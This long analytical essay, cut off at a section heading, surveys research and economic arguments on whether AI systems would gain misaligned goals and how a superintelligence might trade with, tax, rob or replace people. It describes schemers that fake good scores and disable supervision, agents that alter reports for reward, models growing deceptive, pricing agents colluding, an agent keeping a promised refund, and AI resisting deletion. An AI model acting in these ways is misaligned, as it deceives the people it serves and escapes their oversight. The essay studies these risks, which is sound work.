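Developers train a model by running it on many examples and scoring the results. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers don't write goals into the model themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training to natural selection. Their book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives the example of squirrels, which survive the winter because they have an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel that understood winter could plan for it and would probably lose fewer nuts than real squirrels, which failed to recover 70 percent or more in the studies the supplement mentions. But planning takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive before they could evolve one, so they evolved the urge instead.

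The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Evolution could link pleasure to sweetness much more easily than to the idea of nutrition. The difference hardly mattered while sweet food meant fruit, but it began to matter when people learned to make biscuits. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson's review of the book, adds the examples of sucralose, an artificial sweetener, and sex with contraception. Someone who knew only that evolution favours creatures with many descendants would have struggled to predict either.

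If developers reward an AI model whenever a user presses the thumbs-up button, the model might learn to seek approval rather than to give good advice. Good advice usually earns a thumbs-up, but so does flattery, and the ratings don't show which one the developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's models have learned to seek approval, and they point to chatbots that kept flattering users who were losing touch with reality. They expect a superintelligence to want something stranger than approval, and to cause human extinction as a side effect of getting it.

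Critics reply that AI training differs importantly from evolution. Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but that a language model is exposed to human values throughout its training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a similar point about concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, though it grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

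This difference makes it more likely that a model's goals will at least be recognisable to us, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the ratings. Training on a great deal of human writing gives a model the concepts of both helping people and seeming to help them, and a thumbs-up rewards both.

Developers can also check their results, which evolution couldn't. A dog breeder does something similar by testing every litter for gentleness and not breeding from the dogs that bite. This method stops working if an AI system becomes capable enough to behave well only while developers are watching.

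### Different motives with the same score

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to predict which motives training will produce. It compares possible motives by how far the actions that follow from each one during training would cause training to keep it.

Suppose a developer trains the cannery's purchasing agent on a thousand practice weeks, and the owner's review provides the score. In 980 of those weeks, the agent scores best by buying packaging well. In the other 20, it could score higher by altering the stock report. An agent that only wanted the cannery to be well supplied would miss the extra points in those 20 weeks, so training would push slightly against its motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motive that would miss none of them:

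| Type | What drives the agent | What it might do with more power |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants high scores, or to be the agent that the developer keeps | Take control of the scoring |
| Schemer | It has some other long-term goal, and scores well so that the developer will release it | Disable supervision and gather resources |
| Kludge | It has a collection of habits that happened to score well | Repeat the habits, often clumsily |

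All three would place the same orders in training and alter the same 20 reports, so they would get the same scores. Any prediction of which one training produces has to rest on something else. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies to every task, and training may favour this because it reinforces the same pattern repeatedly. But a schemer also has to keep working out that high scores serve its real goal. That extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it might fade or never develop. These considerations are plausible, but it is hard to say how much weight each deserves.

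Developers could also test a model's motives by truthfully offering it full control over its own training inside a sealed environment, which Redwood Research calls an honest test. A model that cares only about its current score should set it to the maximum, provided it believes the offer. A schemer would probably decline, because it wants to be released. If the developers then train away whatever the test reveals, they may be left with motives that the test can't detect. *From personas to intentions* likewise warns that a model could improve on tests of its behavior while keeping the same bad motives.

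*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, written by one of the model's creators, acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. That reflection "might be the dominant cause" of what the AI ends up wanting. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and AI systems that remember more and exchange ideas could develop a culture of their own after their release. Traders in an agent economy might then pick up many of their goals from one another, and no laboratory would see it happen.

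### Models that compete for customers

Competition can take decades to change what firms are like. A developer can apply market pressure much faster by training a model on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 real products, the model wrote competing sales pitches. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

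In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for misleading or harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and stories. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after this second version of the training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
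|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In a sales pitch, one trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a social media post, another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

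Most of the increases are small, however, and they are less closely tied to success than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points against the untrained model raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. With Qwen, the simpler training raised misrepresentation by 57 percent, or about five more pitches in every thousand, but the model won almost no additional customers.

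El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends on whose approval the model is trained to get.

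Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason. The simulated customers also never received a product, whereas a real customer who received a plastic watch case could complain or leave a bad review. Dishonesty spreads most easily where buyers can't check, as with the cannery owner who never inspects the mines.

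### Prices that nobody agreed on

Agents can also harm customers without telling them anything false. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and included nothing about cooperating, and they could communicate only through their prices.

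If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds, about halfway between those prices. When the instructions stressed profit instead, the agents charged more and earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated this version with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, so the tendency remained after two years of progress.

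The agents wrote plans between rounds, and some mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars seems to have contributed to the agents' pricing.

These results provide little evidence about whether training gives models the wrong final goals, because the agents were pursuing the goal in their instructions and kept prices high as a means to it. The results fit the idea of instrumental goals better than they fit Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. But they also show how a group can seem to have an aim that nobody gave it. Unlike Ines and Tom, who together did not behave like any rational shopper, the two agents together behaved rather like a single monopolist.

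Sellers who use such agents might not intend them to collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it answered no. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several goods to produce also colluded, by dividing the market between them.

Whether prices stay high also depends on details unrelated to the agents' goals. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Agents that had the full record of their rival's prices and set a new price each round could still keep prices high. Other agents worked from a summary and updated their strategy only every 25 rounds, choosing a range of prices and how often to use each. When two of these agents competed,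 their prices fell towards cost.

Bichler and colleagues also tested older pricing programs that use no language model. Most ended up near the competitive price, but two copies of one simple statistical rule kept prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. That rule has no concept of a cartel or a price war, so high prices alone are very weak evidence of what the sellers want or understand.

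Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, gives models more freedom. Each model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and writing emails. Fish and colleagues note that models colluded with their competitors when they could communicate with them. Andon Labs (2026) also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it is hard to tell how much of the ruthlessness came from the model's training and how much from the instructions. However, a business owner might well write similar instructions.

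### Consistent preferences and random mistakes

A wrong goal is more dangerous if a system pursues it consistently. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues tested for consistency in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes. A model might choose a cure for malaria over a new car, the car over a holiday, and the holiday over the cure. These choices are circular, so no outcome ranks first. Larger models made circular choices less often, and a single score for each outcome predicted their choices better.

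Some of the rankings were also disturbing. For example, models' choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, which no developer is likely to have intended. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But the models were answering hypothetical questions, and a model can give consistent answers without acting on them, just as a person might always rank opera above television in surveys and still watch television every evening.

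*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, looks at consistency in the mistakes models make. Suppose the cannery needs 100 cases of cans, and we give two agents the same task many times. One always orders 110 cases, while the other orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both are always wrong by ten cases, so the average squared error is 100 for each. In general, this error splits into two parts:

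average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average order is from the right one, and variance is how much the orders scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues measure a system's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. The first agent's incoherence would be 0 because its error is all bias, and the second's would be 1 because its error is all variance.

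Researchers found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers therefore think that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion may not last as models improve. Tasks that are hard for today's models may be easy for later ones, and larger models were more coherent on easy tasks. The two studies are also more compatible than they first seem, since *Utility Engineering* tests quick choices, while the other study found that incoherence grows over long stretches of work.

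Random mistakes also matter less in a group. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of each agent and uses their average order. If the copies of the erratic agent make their mistakes independently, their average will usually be within a case or two of 100. The copies of the biased agent will still order 110. So a company could make a shared mistake much more consistently than any single copy would, even if each copy is erratic.

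### How bad lessons spread

Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class.

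This suggests that a model trained to take certain actions may also learn what sort of character would take them, drawing on what it has read about people. If so, the critics of the evolution comparison are right that human concepts shape a model's motives, but those concepts include the swindler as well as the good doctor. A company that trains its sales agent to exaggerate might end up with one that also falsifies the accounts. El and Zou didn't test for this, since they checked each model only on the kind of message it was trained to write.

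El and Zou cite work in which tiny additions to a model were enough to produce the effect. They also cite work on a defence that kept the model close to its original behavior, which reduced the problem but made the model perform worse. A more promising method, called inoculation prompting, uses the same idea as the security class. Developers tell the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn to be dishonest in general. Redwood Research thinks this could let a model with good goals score nearly as highly as one whose only goal is reward.

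### Beyond the models anyone has tested

A more capable model's motives wouldn't necessarily be easier to identify. Suppose the cannery owner moves her purchasing agent to a far more capable model, and in tests it sometimes spends more than she has authorised. She would learn from the tests that the agent isn't reliably obedient, but not what its motives are.

The agent might exceed its authority because it seeks a high score, because it has learned that finishing a task matters more than following the rules, or because it loses track of its instructions during a long job. The overspending could be what *The Hot Mess of AI* calls bias, which is consistent error, or variance, which is inconsistent error. To find out which, she would have to repeat the same task many times and see whether the agent kept making the same mistake.

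Experiments on today's models can reveal trends, such as whether larger models rank outcomes more consistently or whether newer ones still keep prices high, and it is reasonable to expect some of these trends to continue. The experiments tell us much less about what a superintelligence would do with options that no current model has. If we had watched people eat before farming began, we would have seen them choose ripe fruit over unripe, and we might have concluded that they wanted good nutrition. We could have tested this by offering them a biscuit, but only if we had already known how to bake one.

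## Whether a superintelligence would trade with people or take from them

If nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want, we can assume the worst about its goals and ask how it would behave. Suppose it acts as a single agent, needs resources for some purpose of its own, and gives human welfare no weight. It might still trade with people instead of taking what they have, either because they could defend their property or because it wanted them to keep producing things it could use.

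The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works out when this reasoning would restrain a superintelligence. The superintelligence in his model has the goal of making paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. It seeks resources as greedily as instrumental convergence suggests. Thompson then removes people's defences from the model one at a time.

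### When people can punish it

In the first case, governments can still hurt the system. The system chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people choose whether to punish it. They might fine it, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. For the system, unpunished theft is best, buying is second best and punished theft is worst, so it will buy the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing. But people won't punish a theft if doing so would harm them more than the theft did, and the system can foresee this. It could therefore get away with many small thefts, which people would put up with as shops put up with some shoplifting.

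In Thompson's model, punishment is either certain or absent, but we can add a probability. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 5 to the system, unpunished theft is worth 8, and punished theft is worth −3. If the chance of punishment is *p*, theft is worth 8(1 − *p*) − 3*p* on average, or 8 − 11*p*. This is less than 5 when *p* is greater than 3/11, so the system would trade if the chance of punishment were above about 27 percent.

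This threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the system lost 30 instead of 3 when punished, an 8 percent chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. But if the theft were worth 800 instead of 8, the chance would have to be above 99 percent. A system that could take over the world would stand to gain on that scale, and if it succeeded, nobody would be left to punish it.

### When people can leave

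Next, Thompson supposes that the system is strong enough to undo any punishment but has equally strong rivals. Each controls its own territory, and people can move between them. If the local system takes everything people make this year, they will move to a rival's territory, and the system will get less in every later year. A system that cares enough about those later years will take only part of what people make, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

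This case is the closest to an economy run by a few huge automated companies. But people who leave can't take everything with them. The cannery owner could move her skills and perhaps her machines, while a miner would have to leave the mine behind. Leaving also helps only if a rival offers something better. Thompson accepts that the rivals might collude, and if they behaved like the AI sellers that Fish and colleagues studied, they could keep their demands high without any agreement.

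### When one patient system rules

In the third case, there is only one ruler and people cannot leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an interest in what its people produce, because if it takes everything, they have no reason to produce much next year.

Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The system can seize all 100 tonnes once, after which people produce nothing worth taking, or it can take 40 tonnes every year. How it chooses depends on its patience. Let δ be the value it places on a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. A yearly share of 40 tonnes is then worth

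40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 ÷ (1 − δ)

This is more than 100 when δ is greater than 0.6. So the system will prefer the yearly share if a tonne next year is worth more to it than 0.6 tonnes today.

The less damage a seizure does, the more patient the system has to be to choose the yearly share. If it could seize everything this year and still collect 20 tonnes each year after, it would choose the yearly share only if δ were at least 0.75. In general, δ must be at least (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*), where *S* is the amount it can seize at once, *T* is the yearly share, and *s* is what it could take each year after a seizure. The same formula applies when people can leave, but *s* is then small because they would leave after a seizure.

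Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax so that people would invest more. He also warns against a proposal in AI safety to build systems that care only about the near future. The proposal is meant to give these systems less reason to seek power, but it would also give a powerful one less reason to leave anything for next year.

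People might survive under a patient ruler without living well. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery, since an owner that wanted the most output over time would give its slaves food, medicine and education if these made them more productive. He sees this as some protection against pointless cruelty. But it doesn't protect people who will never produce more than they consume, such as many of the old and the seriously ill.

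### When people demand payment first

In the last case, which seems the most hopeless, the system is too strong to punish and will have only one chance to take anything, perhaps because others will soon claim the same zinc. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can protect themselves by producing only enough for their own needs, which leaves nothing worth stealing. A system that wants more must pay them in advance.

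Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the system, and it could gain 4 by ignoring people and doing something else. The zinc arrives after the payment, so the system will pay if the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Otherwise, it will leave people alone, and they will be poor but alive. This defence also doesn't require everyone to act together, because each miner has her own reason not to stockpile zinc that someone else could steal.

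Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the system, they can't escape from it, and it is short-sighted. The first two are likely to occur together, because a system stronger than every government and every rival would be impossible to punish and could also leave people with nowhere to go. Their safety would then depend on whether the system was short-sighted.

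### When it can replace them

All four cases assume that people make something the system can't make more cheaply itself with their land, energy and materials. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote, suggesting that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc. If he is wrong, people lose most of their bargaining power. If they threatened to stop mining zinc, the system could send machines to dig up the ore.

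Even the patient ruler would then have a reason to remove people. People produce 100 tonnes, of which the ruler takes 40 and leaves them 60. If it replaced them with its own machines, it could keep everything the machines produced beyond what was needed to run them. It would gain from the replacement if that surplus were more than 40 tonnes, even if the machines produced less than 100 tonnes in total.

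Suppose the machines would provide 50 tonnes of zinc a year, but in the first year the changeover would lose the system the equivalent of 60 tonnes, even after counting everything it seized from people. The table shows the total present value of each choice, in tonnes of zinc, for systems with different amounts of patience.

| Value of next year compared with this year (δ) | Seize everything once | Take 40 every year | Replace people |
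|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | −10 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 800 | 890 |

The impatient system loots, the moderately patient one taxes, and the very patient one replaces people, because it will accept lower returns now for slightly higher returns forever. With these numbers, replacement is the best choice when δ is above about 0.91. Patience therefore protects people only up to a point. The long life that Thompson expects to restrain a superintelligence could also make it more willing to invest in replacing them.

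People could offer the ruler a larger share. If they could live on 45 tonnes, the ruler could collect 55, and the machines would no longer be worth buying. But people must keep enough to live on, and the machines will presumably improve. Once the machines provide more than people can hand over, buying them will be worthwhile whatever people offer.

Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for instance by polluting their air. They might then be able to pay it to stop, but they would have difficulty finding something to pay with, because the system doesn't need their work and could take their land if it wanted it.

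### Why people don't trade with ants

A common argument against expecting a superintelligence to trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, disagrees that this is because ants have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls or keep other insects off crops, and nobody can force them to do this work.

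Ants would also be cheap to hire. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. We don't make this deal because we can't tell the ants what we want or promise to pay them for it. Even if we could tell them only that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off.

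An AI system can talk to people, so an inability to communicate wouldn't prevent trade. Some people object that a superintelligence would have thoughts we couldn't grasp. Grace replies that a useful bargain needs only a few simple ideas, such as "I will pay you to move," which almost anyone can understand.

Grace is right that great power doesn't by itself make trade pointless. But ants are useful to us because they can do things we can't do cheaply ourselves. If a shop sold ant-sized cleaning robots for a dollar, we might not hire the ants even if they spoke English. Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. People could still offer to get out of the way, but that is a weak bargaining position. A builder who could talk to the ants under a planned road might save their lives by warning them to leave, but he probably wouldn't pay them for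 the land.

### The cost of sparing people

People might also survive because a superintelligence that could build machines throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence wouldn't leave people the sunlight they need just because it was a tiny share of the total. When a large company decides whether to collect a $5 debt, it compares the $5 with the cost of collecting it, not with its total revenue. In the same way, a superintelligence would compare the value of the sunlight with whatever it gained by sparing people. If it gave their welfare no weight and they had nothing else to offer, it would gain nothing, so even a very small loss of sunlight would be reason enough not to spare them.

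This argument is sound if the system gives people no weight. If it cared about them even slightly, that might be enough for them to survive, provided that sparing them took few enough resources. Even an indifferent system would leave people alone while removing them would take more resources than it would gain from their land and energy. But people who could build a rival superintelligence would also be a threat, which would give the system another reason to remove them, or at least to control them.

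### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about what AI wants and more about whether it obeys the law. He compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't need the locals to share her values, but she does want low prices and protection from thieves. If the machines follow the same laws with people as they do with each other, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich economy.

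This partly addresses the problem of replacement, because people who live on their savings don't need anyone to buy their work. Hanson also thinks good law is easier to achieve than good values. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems they built, would keep certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson calls contracts a "far easier, safer and more workable approach", in which older generations could pay younger ones to remain loyal to them in particular ways.

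*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* replies that shared values would be much better than trade if people could get them. You gain a lot from doing business with the world economy, but you would gain far more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an AI that shares our values.

The main objection to Hanson is that powerful machines might stop enforcing a law that protects people who can't defend themselves. Grace considers this objection in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She begins with the same problem of replacement, in which a strong agent gains by robbing a weak one if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the weak one might produce with it. But she points out that this case has only one strong agent, and that the result may be different when there are many.

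Grace treats law as a promise by a large group to side with anyone who is attacked. Agents with more than half of the group's power would have to break this promise together to rob a weak minority. Whoever first suggested it would risk being reported and punished. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, and some of the robbers might be the next victims.

Suppose ten equally powerful AI systems could rob everybody on Earth. Each would gain 1 unit from the robbery but lose 30 if the others later turned on it. If robbing people raised the chance of this by five percentage points, each system's expected loss would be 1.5 units, so the systems would do better to leave people alone. But if they all saw people as a special case, so that the chance rose by only one point, the expected loss would be 0.3 units and they would do better to rob people.

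For this reason, Grace fears any obvious line where the law might stop applying. She thinks people would be safer among many kinds of machine, with some mixtures of human and machine in between, and that separate laws for people and AI would be dangerous. The line may be hard to blur, however, because people need food and machines don't. Her evidence from history is also uncertain. She believes the law usually protects even hated minorities to some extent, but she says she hasn't studied this extensively and that people often rob minorities "under the guise of justice".

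Grace acknowledges that law gives no protection against an agent more powerful than everyone else combined. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that good laws would have to prevent any single power from taking over. Hanson's proposal therefore suits an economy with many powerful AI systems much better than a world with one dominant superintelligence.

### Property and contracts for AI

Hanson wants AI to respect human property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that people also respect AI's property, by letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own things and sue for damage, as companies already can. The argument depends on whether AI responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious.

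Under current law, an AI system belongs to its owner, who can delete or retrain it at any time. An owner who finds that a system has the wrong goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and a capable system has good reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with illustrative payoffs, in which to "attack" means to try to disable the other side permanently.

| | People attack | People don't attack |
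|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI doesn't attack** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had kept the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible choices by each side leave both worse off.

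Threats of punishment may not deter a system that expects its owner to delete it, because punishment would leave it no worse off. In Thompson's zinc example, the system bought its zinc because honest trade was worth 5. If its owner were going to delete it anyway, and deletion was as bad as punishment, honest trade would be worth −3, the same as being punished for theft. Theft would then be the better choice unless punishment was certain.

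A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would work. The right would burden people, so AI couldn't trust them to respect it for long.

They hope ordinary trade can keep the peace. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than winning the war. Both sides would then gain more from peace, as long as they expected to keep trading.

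This calculation counts later trades as equal in value to earlier ones. Discounting the future can make war the better choice however many trades follow, although Salib and Goldstein say it would only increase the number of trades needed. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than war. The amount of trade per year therefore matters. A system that valued next year at 95 percent of this year would prefer peace if trade brought it more than 250 a year, or 84 trades, which a large economy could easily provide.

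A more serious problem is that the prize for winning stays at 5,000. If trade makes people richer, the AI could take more from them, and if the AI becomes stronger, it will be less likely to lose. The gains from trade would have to keep growing for trade to remain the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in neither case could one group cheaply replace the other with machines.

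The main objection to the proposal is that it may stop working when AI becomes most dangerous. Salib and Goldstein intend it for systems of "moderate power", which might win a war against people but couldn't be sure of it. They think some systems far more intelligent than people could still be in this position, if human work remained useful to them. But they accept that the proposal would fail if human work lost its value, or if AI ran short of something people also need. A system short of energy, for example, would have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

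For similar reasons, they would deny AI any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, since each of these could make it much more powerful before people could react. These limits might be hard to maintain once AI systems had their own money, because a system that couldn't legally improve itself could pay a laboratory in another country to do it.

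## Whether an automated economy keeps a place for people

An AI system that honoured every contract and never stole from or attacked anyone could still leave people poor if it could make everything they sell more cheaply. The economy would then stop needing people, first as workers and perhaps later as customers and citizens.

### A wage that doesn't cover the rent

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The same holds for people and machines. Suppose that in an hour the cannery's AI system can write 100 reports or use its robots to pack 20 crates, while a worker named Marta can write one report or pack two crates. The system gives up five reports for every crate it packs, while Marta gives up only half a report. If the system gives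 her two reports for each crate she packs, it gives up two reports per crate instead of five, and she gets four reports for an hour's work instead of one.

People may always have some trade worth making, but it might not pay much. Suppose the system costs $5 an hour to run and can pack two crates for $0.50. If Marta takes an hour to pack two crates, nobody will pay her more than $0.50 for that hour. She is better off trading with the system than not trading, but if she needs $2 an hour to live on, her pay won't cover it.

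In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect this question to the comparison between people and ants. A superintelligence might keep trading with much weaker creatures because it has other uses for its time. The value of that time gives it a reason to hire Marta, but also limits how much it would pay her.

### Restrepo's economy of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how this limit would affect a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or making deliveries. Other work is supplementary, such as performing live music, which people value but the rest of the economy can grow without expanding.

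Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. The reason is that the number of people is roughly fixed. If only people drove lorries, automated factories would produce more and more cans that nobody could deliver, and at some point it would become profitable to let computers drive too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. A large enough country produces both goods and sets their prices.

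In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the amount of machine computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Together, workers earn *A* × *H*, which doesn't grow with *Q*. Suppose *H* is 100 and *A* is $1. With 100 units of machine computing, output is $200 and workers get $100, or half. With 9,900 units, output is $10,000 and workers still get $100, or 1 percent.

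Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. The second estimate is very speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it. All human brains together perform at most about 10^28 operations per second, so computers would only have to reach 10^30 for wages to fall to around 1 percent of income.

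Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. In his model, a competitive market already arranges production as efficiently as possible, so total output would not rise if some of the workers left to set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Their wages in the AI economy must therefore be at least as high as the value of what they would produce there.

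On this argument Marta shouldn't go hungry, because she and her neighbours could ignore the machines and feed one another as before. But they would need land, and Restrepo accepts that the proof no longer holds if production also depends on other scarce resources, because people outside the AI economy would have to compete with it for those resources. Marta's rent might rise, for example, if a data centre would pay more for the field.

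He replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and that AI would probably help expand the supply of land and energy. The rise in the total may do little for tenants, who have no income from land. The proof also covers only the total, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained.

### How wages could fall on the way

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes the transition as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as factories and equipment. Suppose 100 people at the cannery share ten tasks, and machines take over eight of them. All 100 now compete to do the other two, so their wages fall. If the owner builds more plants, each new plant needs people for those two tasks, and wages recover. But if automation outpaces the construction of new plants, wages can fall even though machines never take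 over every task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More tasks, but slowly | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
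| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then further tasks slowly | They collapse, then recover and grow again |

These collapses seem to conflict with Restrepo's proof. The results probably differ because Restrepo's workers need only their skills to produce, while Korinek and Suh's also need capital. A zone without AI would need its own factories, and their owners might earn more by using them to serve the AI economy.

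Restrepo also expects some workers' pay to drop suddenly during the transition if automation is limited by know-how rather than computing. When computing is scarce, companies automate a job only once they can spare enough of it, and wages move smoothly. When computing is plentiful, a company can automate a job as soon as someone works out how. Court interpreters, for example, might earn more and more because only they could do one remaining part of the work. Once a program could do that part, their pay would drop straight to the cost of the computing.

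No such collapse has happened yet. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported "no widespread displacement" in the title of an update to their study of American employment. But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This could be an early sign that companies are hiring fewer beginners because AI can do their work, though the gap alone doesn't show what caused it.

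The absence of broad job losses is good evidence that the aggressive scenario has not begun. It is weaker evidence against the baseline scenario, in which wages also grow at first. To workers, the early years of that scenario would look much like those of an economy with no unusual change ahead.

### A superintelligence with no customers

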